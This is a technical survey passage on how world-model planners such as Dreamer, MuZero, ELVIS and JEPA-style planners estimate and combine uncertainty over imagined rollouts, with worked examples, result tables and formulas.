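Berger and colleagues used four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control problems. One task was swinging up a pole on a cart, and the other three were making different legged bodies run or hop. The agents learned from 64-by-64-pixel images. For each task, the researchers trained two versions of a recurrent state-space model, one with Gaussian codes and one with categorical codes, as in DreamerV2 and DreamerV3. They trained each version five times, for one million environment steps per run, and measured disagreement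 among a separate ensemble of five latent predictors.

To measure physical error, they added a decoder that reads the body's position from the latent state, which had a negligible effect on the agents' performance. They then imagined 50-step rollouts, ran the same actions in the simulator, and computed the average absolute difference between the decoded and simulated body positions. For each training run, they chose ten familiar starting states, which had the lowest disagreement in a pool of earlier rollouts, and ten unfamiliar ones, which had the highest. For comparison, they made one-step predictions, each starting from a newly encoded image.

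The physical error grew in rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar states. Disagreement stayed low for all 50 steps from familiar states, while from unfamiliar states it started high but soon fell to the same level. One-step predictions stayed accurate from familiar states and became more accurate from unfamiliar ones as new images arrived.

Berger and colleagues attribute the falling disagreement to an attractor, a region towards which the model's predictions tend to move. They projected latent states onto two dimensions and drew the average direction of movement at each point. Rollouts from unfamiliar states joined the main flow through regions well covered by the training data, where ensemble members agree. Another ensemble predicted the physical state of a similar simulated cheetah instead of a latent state. From an unfamiliar state, its predictions became unstable and its uncertainty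 was high, so a planner could have rejected the rollout.

In rollouts from 1,000 random starting states per training run, the model also systematically predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator, although its one-step predictions were accurate. Berger and colleagues suggest that the well-covered regions coincide with successful behaviour. If the imagined robot drifts from a stumble into its usual run, the reward model predicts the reward for running. A planner that subtracts disagreement from reward would then penalise the stumble briefly and give the imagined running nearly its full predicted reward.

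### How far the evidence goes

The evidence that disagreement misses accumulated error is stronger than the evidence for the attractor. Berger and colleagues call their analysis of the attractor qualitative. The Gaussian model's latent state has 230 dimensions, and states that look close in a two-dimensional projection may be far apart in the full space. A rollout that moves towards familiar states may also be correct, since a competent policy may recover from a real stumble and return to its usual gait.

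The choice of starting states could also explain some of the fall in disagreement. Disagreement is noisy, so choosing the states where it is highest favours those where noise has raised it. Later values would then tend to be lower even without an attractor. The choice of starting states can't explain the results from familiar states, where disagreement stayed flat while the error grew. The unfamiliar states also came from rollouts of the trained agents, so they don't show what would happen with a new object or a different floor.

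The decoder adds some error, and Berger and colleagues acknowledge that its quality is limited. But it decoded one-step predictions from familiar states well, so it is unlikely to account for all the growth in error. A larger concern is that the policy chose each action in response to the imagined body, while the simulator replayed those actions without adjusting them to the simulated body. A runner that is slightly out of step may fall, so a small early error can cause a large difference in position and reward. A planner that commits to a long action sequence has the same problem, but an agent that reacts to new images might earn more reward than the replay did.

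*GIRL* (2026) describes the opposite drift in Dreamer-style models, where small errors push imagined states away from the training data. In *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) also found that imagined rollouts moved away from familiar states. Their rollouts used random actions, whereas Berger and colleagues used a trained policy, which may have steered rollouts back towards familiar behaviour.

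Wen and colleagues found that common uncertainty signals often respond weakly when an agent's actions are replaced with random ones during imagination. They divided the signal under random actions by its value under the original actions, so 1 means no response. The table compares an ensemble with their own method, LucidWM, on the walker, cheetah and pendulum tasks, in that order.

| World model | Type | Latent ensemble | LucidWM |
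|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Recurrent | 1.04, 1.04, 0.91 | 1.30, 2.33, 1.33 |
| R2-Dreamer | Recurrent, no image reconstruction | 1.33, 1.04, 0.96 | 3.11, 2.76, 1.53 |
| EMERALD | Transformer | 1.53, 1.72, 1.34 | 3.13, 3.67, 2.06 |
| OC-STORM | Transformer | 4.18, 2.18, 0.86 | 5.62, 4.30, 2.29 |

The ensemble barely responded in DreamerV3 and usually responded more in the two transformer models, so the weakness may depend on the architecture. However, these ratios don't compare disagreement with physical error.

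*SmallWorlds* (2025) measured prediction error over long rollouts in four models. The error grew exponentially in one model and less in the other three, possibly because those three gradually lost information about the starting situation and relied instead on the general dynamics they had learned, which would fit a drift towards typical futures. *MEND* (2026) studied models with a fixed encoder and found that physically invalid predictions in long rollouts are concentrated in parts of the latent state. None of these studies repeats Berger and colleagues' comparison outside recurrent state-space models.

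### Combining uncertainty over a rollout

A planner has to turn a sequence of uncertainty values into a decision about the whole plan. Suppose a plan has uncertainties of 0.9, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, while its physical error grows from 2 to 5, 9, 14 and 20 centimetres. With a limit of 0.35, a planner that uses the last value (0.1) or the mean (0.32) accepts the plan, and one that uses the maximum (0.9) rejects it.

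The next table adds two more plans and two more rules. The product rule treats $1 - u$ as the trust in a step with uncertainty $u$ and multiplies it over all steps. For both the sum and the product, the limit is the value given by five steps that each have an uncertainty of 0.35.

| Rule | Accept if | 0.9, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | Five steps at 0.3 | Fifty steps at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | ≤ 0.35 | 0.1, accept | 0.3, accept | 0.1, accept |
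| Mean | ≤ 0.35 | 0.32, accept | 0.3, accept | 0.1, accept |
| Maximum | ≤ 0.35 | 0.9, reject | 0.3, accept | 0.1, accept |
| Sum | ≤ 1.75 | 1.6, accept | 1.5, accept | 5.0, reject |
| Product of $1-u$ | ≥ 0.116 | 0.044, reject | 0.168, accept | 0.005, reject |

Mean uncertainty can make a bad plan look better as the plan gets longer. Five more steps at 0.1 would lower the first plan's mean from 0.32 to 0.21, although those steps all follow from the same uncertain start. Using the highest uncertainty so far avoids this. MOReL ends a rollout once uncertainty crosses a threshold, which has the same effect as limiting the maximum. But a single falsely high estimate then rules out a plan, and the maximum doesn't grow with the error.

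Berger and colleagues did not test the maximum, but their results show that it would fail in rollouts from familiar states, where disagreement stayed low throughout. In rollouts from unfamiliar states, it would retain the early warning. The sum and product would still change with every step, but if each step had the same low uncertainty, they would depend only on the number of steps.

Infoprop, which Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, limits both single steps and the running total. It also changes how the rollout proceeds. The usual method draws each next state from a randomly chosen ensemble member, which adds the members' disagreement to the rollout as if it were noise in the environment. For one coordinate, let $\bar\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ be the ensemble's combined estimates of the mean and the environment's noise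 variance, and let $\sigma_\Delta^2$ be the variance of the members' means. The usual draw $\hat s$ then has variance $\sigma^2 + \sigma_\Delta^2$. Infoprop pulls it towards the mean and adds a smaller amount of fresh standard Gaussian noise $\eta$:

$$\tilde s = \bar\mu + K(\hat s - \bar\mu) + \sqrt{(1-K)\,\sigma^2}\;\eta, \qquad K = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \sigma_\Delta^2}.$$

The variance of $\tilde s$ is $K^2(\sigma^2 + \sigma_\Delta^2) + (1-K)\sigma^2 = \sigma^2$, so the rollout has only the variance estimated for the environment. If $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma_\Delta^2$ are both 1, the usual draw has variance 2 and Infoprop's has variance 1. The fresh noise has variance $(1-K)\sigma^2$, which is zero when the members agree. Infoprop uses the entropy of this noise to measure how much information about the real next state is lost at each step. It ends the rollout when the information lost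 at one step, or in total so far, exceeds a limit set from recorded data.

On a simulated hopping robot, Infoprop's rollouts of up to 100 steps matched the distribution of real data better than those of two older methods, which lasted 10 or 11 steps. But learning was unstable on a humanoid body. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) also describes a small one-wheeled robot that used Infoprop to learn to race from 11 minutes of real driving.

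All of these tests used physical states, and the 2026 paper leaves latent models to future work. Infoprop assumes that the ensemble's average prediction has negligible bias wherever it lets a rollout continue. A pull towards familiar states would be such a bias. The limit on single steps could still end a rollout that starts from an unfamiliar state before the drift began.

LucidWM has been tested in latent models, and it uses the product. It works with categorical codes and interprets the predictor's outputs as a total amount of evidence $S$ for each transition. The model's doubt is

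$$u = \frac{W}{W + S}, \qquad W = 2,$$

so $S = 198$ gives a doubt of 0.01. An extra training term pulls $S$ towards zero, while the prediction loss keeps it high for combinations of state and action in the training data. The planner then multiplies the reward at each imagined step by the trust accumulated up to that step, so a doubtful transition reduces the value of everything after it.

Wen and colleagues tested whether this trust can pick out bad predictions by discarding the least trusted fifth of the steps in 15-step rollouts. On the cheetah task with camera images, discarding steps by accumulated trust removed 32% of the prediction error, compared with 19% when they used only the doubt at each step. Much of this benefit comes from the fact that later steps tend to have lower accumulated trust. In a related test on three tasks, discarding the latest steps worked about as well as discarding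 the least trusted ones. When they compared only steps at the same depth, using trust still removed some error on all three tasks, up to 23%.

These results favour accumulating doubt over using each value separately. But Wen and colleagues note that the prediction loss doesn't determine the total evidence, so the total depends on the extra training term. Deep evidential regression has the same weakness. A trust of 0.3 therefore doesn't mean a plan has a 30% chance of being predicted correctly.

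### Shorter rollouts and new observations

The simplest response is to imagine fewer steps. DreamerV3's actor learns from 16-step rollouts, so about two-thirds of each 50-step test rollout lies beyond that length. A shorter rollout leaves less time for errors to accumulate, but it can end before the consequences of a plan appear. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that a short rollout can be useful without showing that a plan meets a long-term safety condition.

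Short rollouts can also make learning harder. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) trained robot policies that take images and instructions as input. Within the range it tested, longer imagined rollouts produced better policies, possibly because more of them succeeded and earned a reward. But its world model had special training for long rollouts. In a model in the style of LeWorldModel, several rollouts began to go substantially wrong at around step 50, so a safe length for one model may be too long for another.

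Frequent re-encoding of real observations removes much of the inherited error. In Berger and colleagues' study, one-step predictions tested this directly in a latent model, and the predicted rewards and the predictions for familiar states were accurate. But new observations arrive only after the robot has acted. A robot that moves at 2 metres per second and re-encodes every half-second travels a metre before it can correct its plan. Re-encoding also can't restore details that the encoder drops.

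Wen and colleagues combined new observations with their uncertainty measure in a maze where they had repainted part of a dead end. The agent turned around when uncertainty stayed above a threshold for three frames. It reached the goal in 190 steps, compared with 362 for the same agent without this rule. That comparison is one example with one random seed, but on two altered maps, 143 of the 145 turns triggered by the rule happened inside a changed room.

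### Changing the latent dynamics

Berger and colleagues suspect that the drift comes from how such models learn. If so, better uncertainty estimates alone won't remove it. One alternative they mention comes from *On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, in which Becker and Neumann (2022) identify a flaw in how recurrent state-space models infer latent states.

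During training, these models can't use a later observation to revise an earlier belief. Becker and Neumann give an example in which someone says there is a hamster in a box, and then a cat jumps out. A model that can't revise its first belief has to learn that hamsters sometimes turn into cats, so it overestimates how random the world is. In a simple simulated system with a known noise variance of 0.01, training without such revision produced a much larger estimate, while training with it recovered the correct value.

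Becker and Neumann argue that the excess noise accidentally helps Dreamer by preventing overconfident predictions. Their replacement, the variational recurrent Kalman network (VRKN), revises earlier beliefs and represents epistemic uncertainty with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the predictor. It matched the original model on standard control tasks and earned more reward when objects blocked the view, images were missing or sensors ran at different rates. Adding dropout to the original model made no difference on average. These tests, on latent planners and Dreamer agents, measured reward, so they don't show whether the VRKN avoids the drift.

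The VRKN's design might even encourage drift. At every step, the model multiplies each latent coordinate by a factor between 0.1 and 0.99, then adds an offset. If the factors and offsets stayed fixed, any difference between two starting states would shrink. At a factor of 0.9, only 0.5% would remain after 50 steps. But the factors and offsets depend on the current state and action, so the full model might not behave this way.

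A transition that shrinks differences can look desirable. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) analyses a learned transition that stretches distances by at most a factor $L$ and has a one-step error of at most $\epsilon$. Adding up the errors gives

$$\lVert \hat z_H - z_H \rVert \le \epsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 50 steps, the bound is about 0.1 for $L = 0.9$, 0.5 for $L = 1$ and 11.6 for $L = 1.1$. But $\epsilon$ must also cover the model's errors at the latent states the real robot would reach. If the real robot is lying on the floor while the imagined one is running, $\epsilon$ has to include the model's error about a fallen robot, which may be large, even though the ensemble evaluates only the running robot.

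Berger and colleagues also used a sigmoid-based function from Becker and Neumann's work to transform the transition output in their models. If this function limits the transition as it does in the VRKN, it may contribute to the attractor that Berger and colleagues observed. Retraining the models without it would test this.

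## Carrying uncertainty through tree search in MuZero-style planners

A running maximum or a product gives one uncertainty value for each imagined rollout. Monte Carlo tree search compares many rollouts that share their first steps and then branch, so a planner like MuZero also has to combine uncertainty across branches, using latent states that its training constrains very little.

### What a value-equivalent model may merge

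Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, supplied a theory for this kind of training. It rests on the Bellman update, which takes a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that assigns a number to every state:

$$(\mathcal T_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma\, v(s')\big].$$

Here $\pi$ chooses the action, $r$ is the reward and $s'$ is the next state. For a given set of policies and functions, a model is value equivalent to the environment if it produces the same updates as the environment for all of them. Grimm argues that an agent with limited capacity should use it on a model of this kind, and that the principle explains MuZero's success, among other successes. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) points out that such a model can ignore aspects of the environment irrelevant to the task.

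The encoder may therefore merge situations that differ only in ways that don't affect reward. For example, a warehouse robot might be rewarded only for each parcel it delivers. If it knocks over a vase beside the aisle without losing time, its future rewards don't change, so a value-equivalent model can use the same latent state, and therefore the same uncertainty value, whether the vase is intact or broken.

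The choice of policies also matters. Suppose a left turn at either of two junctions gives a reward of 1 and leads to the same place, while a right turn gives 1 at the first junction and −10 at the second. If every policy in the set turns left, a model that merges the junctions still produces all the correct updates. But nothing constrains its prediction for a right turn, which a planner would need when looking for a better policy.

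### How accuracy falls away from familiar behaviour

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how serious this problem is. They trained MuZero agents on three environments without randomness: 30 on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a given sequence of actions, they compared the total discounted reward that the model predicted with the total that the simulator returned.

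When the actions came from the agent's own behaviour, the error was close to zero over short horizons. It grew steadily as the horizon approached the 10 steps that MuZero uses in training (5 in Breakout). The model was therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that supplied its data. He and colleagues also evaluated every possible sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole and 4 actions in the other two environments. The error tended to be larger for sequences that the agent was less likely to choose.

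When models from early in training were used to evaluate the policies that the same agents learned later, the errors were large in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. Such errors limit planning, because a deeper search won't find a good policy that the model undervalues. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the rewards of different policies to diverge.

To isolate the model's contribution to planning, He and colleagues replaced MuZero's value network with random rollouts inside the model. In some runs they also replaced the policy prior, the network that suggests actions to the search, with a uniform distribution. Search without the prior failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but much less well than the same search with a perfect model. When the search used the prior and ran enough simulations, planning outperformed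 the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though the gains were modest compared with those from a perfect model. In Breakout, planning never outperformed the prior.

The prior helps because of how MuZero selects branches. At latent state $z$, the search follows the action with the highest value of

$$Q(z,a) + c\,\pi_\theta(a \mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1 + N(z,a)},$$

where $Q$ is the average return found so far, $N$ counts visits, $\pi_\theta$ is the prior and $c$ changes slowly with the number of visits. If two actions are both untried, one with a prior of 0.01 gets a fiftieth of the exploration term of one with a prior of 0.5. The prior learns to imitate the agent's own behaviour, so it steers the search towards actions that the model predicts well. In Cart Pole, after 2,000 training steps, the simulated paths had smaller value errors with the prior than without it. He and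 colleagues conclude that the prior indirectly takes model uncertainty into account.

The prior is a flawed estimate of uncertainty, though. Its probabilities add up to one in every latent state, so they can rank the actions in an unfamiliar state but don't indicate that all of them are unfamiliar. The prior also gives a low probability to an action that the agent tried thousands of times and abandoned because it led to low rewards, even if the model predicts that action accurately. He and colleagues tested three fairly simple environments with the original training loss, and they do not extend their conclusions to variants such as EfficientZero, which adds a loss term for the latent states.

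### Backing up variances

*Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022) adds an explicit uncertainty estimate to the tree. In ordinary tree search, each simulation follows a path down from the root, adds a leaf and takes the leaf's value from the value network. It then passes the discounted return back up the path, and each node averages the returns it receives. Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search (EMCTS) also stores a variance for each predicted reward and leaf value, and passes these variances up the path.

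The variance of a reward prediction comes from a measure of novelty, $\eta$. If the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$ $C$ times, one choice is $\eta = 1/(C + \epsilon)$ with a small constant $\epsilon$, which gives about 1 after one visit and 0.01 after a hundred. Where there are too many states to count separately, a hash function can group them. Random network distillation (RND) replaces the count with two neural networks. The first keeps its random initial weights, and the second learns to match the first's output on the states and actions the agent has experienced. The gap between their outputs tends to be small for familiar inputs and large for unfamiliar ones.

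A leaf needs a broader measure, because its value depends on everything that might follow. The agent may know a corridor well and still be unsure of its value, if it has never opened the door at the end. Oren and colleagues use the uncertainty Bellman equation, which Brendan O'Donoghue and colleagues proposed in 2018 and which adds up novelty along a path much as a value adds up reward:

$$u(s,a) = \eta(s,a) + \gamma^2 \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, u(s',a').$$

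The discount is squared because multiplying a random quantity by $\gamma$ multiplies its variance by $\gamma^2$. If $\eta$ is 0.01 at every step and $\gamma = 0.9$, then $u = 0.01/(1 - 0.81) \approx 0.053$.

A network $\hat u$ learns to predict $u$ from experience, the way a value network learns values. Its predictions may be too low in unfamiliar states, where they matter most. EMCTS therefore uses the larger of $\hat u$ and $\eta/(1-\gamma^2)$, the total if every later step were as novel as the next.

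For a simulation that collects $T$ rewards before reaching leaf $s_T$, the variance of the return $\nu$ is

$$\operatorname{Var}[\nu] = \sum_{j=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{2j}\operatorname{Var}[\hat R_j] + \gamma^{2T}\operatorname{Var}[\hat V(s_T)].$$

With a discount of 0.9, reward variances of 0.04 and 0.09, and a leaf variance of 1, this gives

$$0.04 + 0.81 \times 0.09 + 0.6561 \times 1 = 0.769,$$

and a standard deviation of about 0.88. The leaf contributes 85% of the variance, so most of the answer depends on $\hat u$.

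The formula assumes independent errors, which is doubtful when the same trained networks make every prediction on the path. Oren and colleagues give an alternative that holds for any correlation, adding discounted standard deviations instead of variances. In the example this gives $0.2 + 0.27 + 0.81 = 1.28$, almost 50% more than under the independence assumption.

Correlation also matters when a node averages many simulations. With independent errors, four returns that each have a standard deviation of 0.88 would average to a value with a standard deviation of 0.44. The planner could then reduce its apparent uncertainty just by searching for longer. But the simulations all use the same networks, and using them again adds no data. Since a covariance never exceeds the product of the two standard deviations, Oren and colleagues bound the uncertainty of the node's value $q$ by the average

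$$\sigma_q = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}[\nu_i]} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}[q]}.$$

For the four returns, $\sigma_q$ stays at 0.88. It falls only if the search moves to branches with lower variance.

### Turning the bonus into a penalty

During the search, EMCTS replaces $q$ with $q + \beta\sigma_q$ and keeps the usual exploration term. As with the weight $w$ in Seyde and colleagues' formula, a positive $\beta$ steers the search toward uncertainty and a negative one steers it away. Suppose route A has a value of 2.0 and the standard deviation of 0.88 from the example, while route B has a value of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2.

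| $\beta$ | Score of route A | Score of route B | Preferred route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.88 | 1.80 | A |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.60 | A |
| −1 | 1.12 | 1.40 | B |

The preference changes at $\beta \approx -0.59$. Oren and colleagues propose using a negative $\beta$ to reduce overestimated values and to learn from fixed datasets. MuZero's Reanalyse procedure already reruns the search on stored experience to produce new training targets, and a pessimistic search could make those targets more cautious. They did not evaluate this version. Oren's master's thesis, *Deep Exploration by Planning With Uncertainty in Deep Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), also mentions pessimistic offline planning as a possible use, but its experiments concern exploration.

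The theory for positive $\beta$ doesn't simply carry over to negative $\beta$. Oren and colleagues prove that if $\beta = 1/\sqrt\delta$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the true value of the best policy is no higher than the largest optimistic score over all policies. The proof applies Chebyshev's inequality only to the truly best policy. Taking the maximum over all policies can only raise this upper bound, so it still holds. A pessimistic planner needs a lower bound that holds for whichever policy it chooses. Because it chooses by comparing estimates, it tends to select policies whose values the model overestimates, so a separate bound for each policy is too weak.

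The multiplier is also large, about 4.5 for 95% confidence, and would subtract 3.9 from route A's value of 2.0. Even for optimism, the theorem covers only an agent that knows the true transitions and learns the rewards. Oren and colleagues acknowledge that it does not apply when the agent learns both.

### Writing programs and crossing Deep Sea

Oren and colleagues first tested EMCTS on writing programs in SUBLEQ, a one-instruction programming language. The agent writes a program one number at a time and receives a reward of 1 if the program passes all its tests. With 16 possible numbers and up to 10 positions, there are about a trillion programs. The easier task is to negate positive inputs, which has a solution of length 2. The harder task is to output the input unchanged, and its shortest known solution has length 6, so a blind search would have to cover about 16 million programs.

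The comparison used AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, which plans with the true rules and learns only values and policies. Over 15 seeds, AlphaZero with EMCTS solved the harder task with far fewer samples than ordinary AlphaZero. One version counted complete states, while another counted only the example input and output before and after running the program, so it treated programs with the same effect as equally familiar. The second version found a correct program much earlier. Merging states can therefore help an agent explore if the merging ignores the right differences. The researchers chose those differences by hand, whereas MuZero's encoder learns which differences to ignore through training on rewards, values and policies.

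The second test was Deep Sea, a grid in which the agent starts at the top left and moves down one row at a time, going left or right. Only one sequence of moves leads to the reward at the bottom right, and each correct move carries a small penalty. On a 40-by-40 grid, random moves reach the goal about once in a trillion attempts. Oren and colleagues compared EMCTS with an agent that also received an exploration bonus, based on $\hat u$ and the novelty of the next action, but did not pass uncertainty through the tree. The table gives their results on the 40-by-40 grid.

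| Transition model and novelty measure | Agent | Seeds that found the goal | Average steps to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True model, RND | EMCTS | 94% of 35 | 10,539 |
| | Bonus without tree uncertainty | 91% of 35 | 22,801 |
| MuZero's latent model, counts | EMCTS | 100% of 23 | 14,339 |
| | Bonus without tree uncertainty | 57% of 21 | 29,945 |
| Model that predicts the true state, RND | EMCTS | 95% of 20 | 15,241 |
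| | Bonus without tree uncertainty | 85% of 20 | 22,497 |

Agents with no bonus never found the goal. The averages leave out seeds that failed, so they understate the advantage of EMCTS with MuZero's latent model. In a separate test of larger grids, with five seeds per size, MuZero with the simpler bonus solved the 40-by-40 grid in two seeds and the 50-by-50 grid in none. EMCTS scaled to the 50-by-50 grid with both AlphaZero and MuZero. Passing uncertainty through the tree clearly helped exploration in this environment.

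The MuZero runs are weaker evidence that a planner can estimate uncertainty from its latent state, because Oren and colleagues gave the agent access to the true environment model during planning, though only to measure novelty. As the search tried actions in latent space, the true model simulated the same actions and passed the real state to a visit counter. If the encoder had merged a visited cell with an unvisited one, the counter would still have counted them separately. Only $\hat u$ was computed from the latent state, and the minimum based on $\eta$ corrected it wherever the counter showed high novelty. The researchers chose this setup to test the search with reliable estimates of local uncertainty.

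The runs also leave out forward propagation. A backup carries uncertainty from later steps to earlier ones, but an error at the first step makes every later latent state doubtful as well. Oren and colleagues describe a simple remedy for environments without randomness, which is to treat every prediction after the first unfamiliar transition as maximally uncertain. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount is 0.9, so the largest possible variances are 1 for a reward and $(1/(1-0.9))^2 = 100$ for a value. A path has an unfamiliar first step with variance 1, and then a second reward and a leaf that look familiar, with variances of 0.01. The two calculations give

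$$\text{backup only: } 1 + 0.81 \times 0.01 + 0.6561 \times 0.01 \approx 1.01,$$

$$\text{with the remedy: } 1 + 0.81 \times 1 + 0.6561 \times 100 \approx 67.4.$$

The first calculation gives a standard deviation of 1.0 and the second gives 8.2. The first is vulnerable to the drift towards familiar states that Berger and colleagues found in Dreamer. The second preserves the high uncertainty from the first step, but a pessimistic planner using it would reject almost any plan with one unfamiliar step.

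Oren and colleagues found that MuZero explored Deep Sea well without the remedy, but good exploration doesn't show that an uncertainty estimate is reliable enough to use as a penalty. The last pair of rows in the table comes closer to a self-contained system, because its RND networks learned from real transitions and then scored the model's predicted states. But the system's state was only the row and column of a grid cell, which avoided the difficulty of encoding a camera image.

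### Comparing value estimates from different depths

Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, found a signal that needs no counter and no extra networks. An agent with a model and a value network can estimate the value of a state in several ways. It can read the value directly, or imagine $k$ steps, add up the predicted rewards and use the value network at the end:

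$$\hat v^{(k)}(s_0) = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^i \hat r_i + \gamma^k\,\hat v(\hat s_k), \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, n.$$

With a perfect model and value function, estimates of a state's value from different rollout depths are all equal. Their standard deviation, called the model-value inconsistency, is therefore above zero only if the model or the value network is wrong. With a discount of 0.9, the value network might return 10 at every step in a familiar state and the predicted reward might always be 1, so the estimates at depths 0, 1 and 2 are all 10. In an unfamiliar state, the values might be 10, 6 and 2 and the rewards 1 and 0, which gives estimates of 10, 6.4 and 2.62 with a standard deviation of 3.0.

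Filos and colleagues tested Muesli, an agent whose model resembles MuZero's, on five video games from the Procgen suite. The inconsistency was low on levels the agent had trained on and higher on new ones. When the agent trained on more levels, the inconsistency on new levels fell and the agent played them better.

They then added the signal to Dreamer as an exploration bonus on a walking task with camera images. To make exploration harder, they set all rewards below a threshold to zero. The table gives scores out of 1,000, averaged over three runs.

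| Agent | Threshold 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 1,000 | 720 | 570 | 80 |
| Planning with the average over depths | 1,000 | 860 | 690 | 210 |
| Average plus inconsistency bonus | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 330 |
| Bonus from an ensemble of value networks | 1,000 | 1,000 | 980 | 280 |
| Bonus from ensembles of models and value networks | 1,000 | 910 | 730 | 210 |

Part of the gain over Dreamer came from planning at decision time, as the second row shows. The bonus added a further gain and performed about as well as an ensemble of value networks.

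Filos and colleagues tested using the signal cautiously in a 5-by-5 grid world with one corner missing from the training data. A policy that avoided inconsistency remained robust when they made movements more random. They leave using the signal in Monte Carlo tree search to future work, although the search already computes most of the necessary estimates.

Value estimates can be consistent and still wrong, because the model's errors can match the value network's. For example, if the model predicts a reward of 1 forever and the value network returns 10, then with a discount factor of 0.9 the estimates agree at every depth, even if the real robot is about to fall. Filos and colleagues expect training on real data to prevent such false agreement, which is plausible only in situations the data cover.

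The inconsistency signal might still catch some of the drift that ensembles miss. If an imagined robot drifted from a stumble into its usual run, a value network trained on real stumbles would give the first state a low value, while the deeper estimates would include the rewards of running, so the estimates would differ. MuZero's estimates could differ in this way because its value network learns partly from real rewards. The Dreamer agent in Filos and colleagues' experiments learned its values only from imagined rollouts, so its value network could learn to expect the same false recovery. Comparing inconsistency with physical error over long rollouts would show whether the signal detects this drift.

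### Ensembles of critics

*ELVIS* (Du, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies an ensemble of value networks, or critics, to latent planning without a tree. It combines a Dreamer-style world model with a planner that samples action sequences and gives more weight to those with better scores. The planner maintains several Gaussians instead of one so that it doesn't average two good but incompatible plans, such as passing an obstacle on the left and on the right.

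The critics' mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ determine how far the planner relies on its imagined future. Their optimistic sum $\mu_t + \beta\sigma_t$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, sets a weight $\lambda_t$. A high sum gives a low weight. The score of a rollout then follows from

$$G_t = \hat r_t + \gamma\big[(1 - \lambda_t)\,\mu_{t+1} + \lambda_t\, G_{t+1}\big].$$

With $\lambda_t$ near 1, the score relies on the rest of the rollout. With a lower $\lambda_t$, it relies more on the critics' estimate for the next state, which limits the effect of later prediction errors.

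Unlike a penalty, this weighting can raise a plan's score when the critics disagree, which matters for safety because it can hide a predicted accident. Let the reward be 1, the discount 0.9 and the critics' mean 8. If the rest of the rollout is worth 12, lowering $\lambda_t$ from 0.95 to 0.5 reduces the score from 11.6 to 10. But if the rest of the rollout includes a predicted fall and is worth only 4, the same change raises the score from 4.8 to 6.4. The weight also fails to distinguish high value from high uncertainty. With $\beta = 1$, critics that all return 10 have the same effect as critics with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2.

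ELVIS ranked first or second against DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, another latent planner, on all 14 simulated control tasks with camera images, using five seeds. Replacing the uncertainty-based weight with a fixed one greatly lowered the average score, as did shortening the planning horizon from 15 steps to 5.

Du and colleagues also trained the three agents in simulation to spray sand evenly over a surface, then ran them on a real robot, where dust hid much of the view. Over five trials each, the surface roughness was 2.2 millimetres for ELVIS, 9.3 for DreamerV3 and 16.3 for TD-MPC2. Wasted sand was 6%, 25% and 47% of the volume needed. The robot trials didn't include a version of ELVIS with a fixed weight, so it's unclear how much the critics' disagreement contributed compared with the memory and the longer planning. All of the tasks gave frequent rewards, from which critics can learn a great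 deal. Planners that search for a goal image have no critics, so they can't use critics' disagreement to measure uncertainty.

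## Energy, prediction spread and ignorance in JEPA planners

A goal-image planner computes an energy for each plan, the distance between the predicted latent state and the goal embedding. A low energy means that the predicted outcome is close to the goal. It doesn't indicate how likely the prediction is to be right, and a deterministic predictor provides no separate estimate of that.

### What an energy measures

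The word comes from physics, where systems are more likely to be in low-energy states. The same formula can turn the energies $E(a)$ of a set of plans into probabilities:

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{-E(a)/T}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-E(a')/T}}.$$

The formula depends on a temperature $T$ that the user chooses. If two plans have energies of 1 and 2, the lower-energy plan gets a probability of 73% at $T = 1$ and 99.995% at $T = 0.1$. These are probabilities of choosing the plan, and they can't describe the world model's reliability because the model is the same in both cases. Arnez and Gomez-Villa also use the formula to give probabilities of choosing plans, and they treat the cross-entropy method as the limit as $T$ goes to zero. A positive temperature corresponds to model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which averages sampled action sequences and gives more weight to those with lower energies.

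Arnez and Gomez-Villa also interpret the energy itself. Suppose the user's preferences over outcomes follow a Gaussian around the goal embedding $z_g$, with variance $\sigma_g^2$ in each direction. The negative logarithm of the preference for a latent state $z$ is then

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma_g^2}\lVert z - z_g \rVert^2 + \text{constant}.$$

On this reading, a low energy means that the user would like the predicted state.

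A small latent distance to the goal doesn't mean that the goal is within reach. The distance between two latent states is the same in both directions, but a robot can tip water out of a cup far more easily than it can put the water back. Arnez and Gomez-Villa note that a symmetric distance can't in general represent the remaining cost of reaching a goal when some actions are irreversible. A planner with a short horizon nevertheless uses the distance between its last predicted state and the goal as a substitute for that cost.

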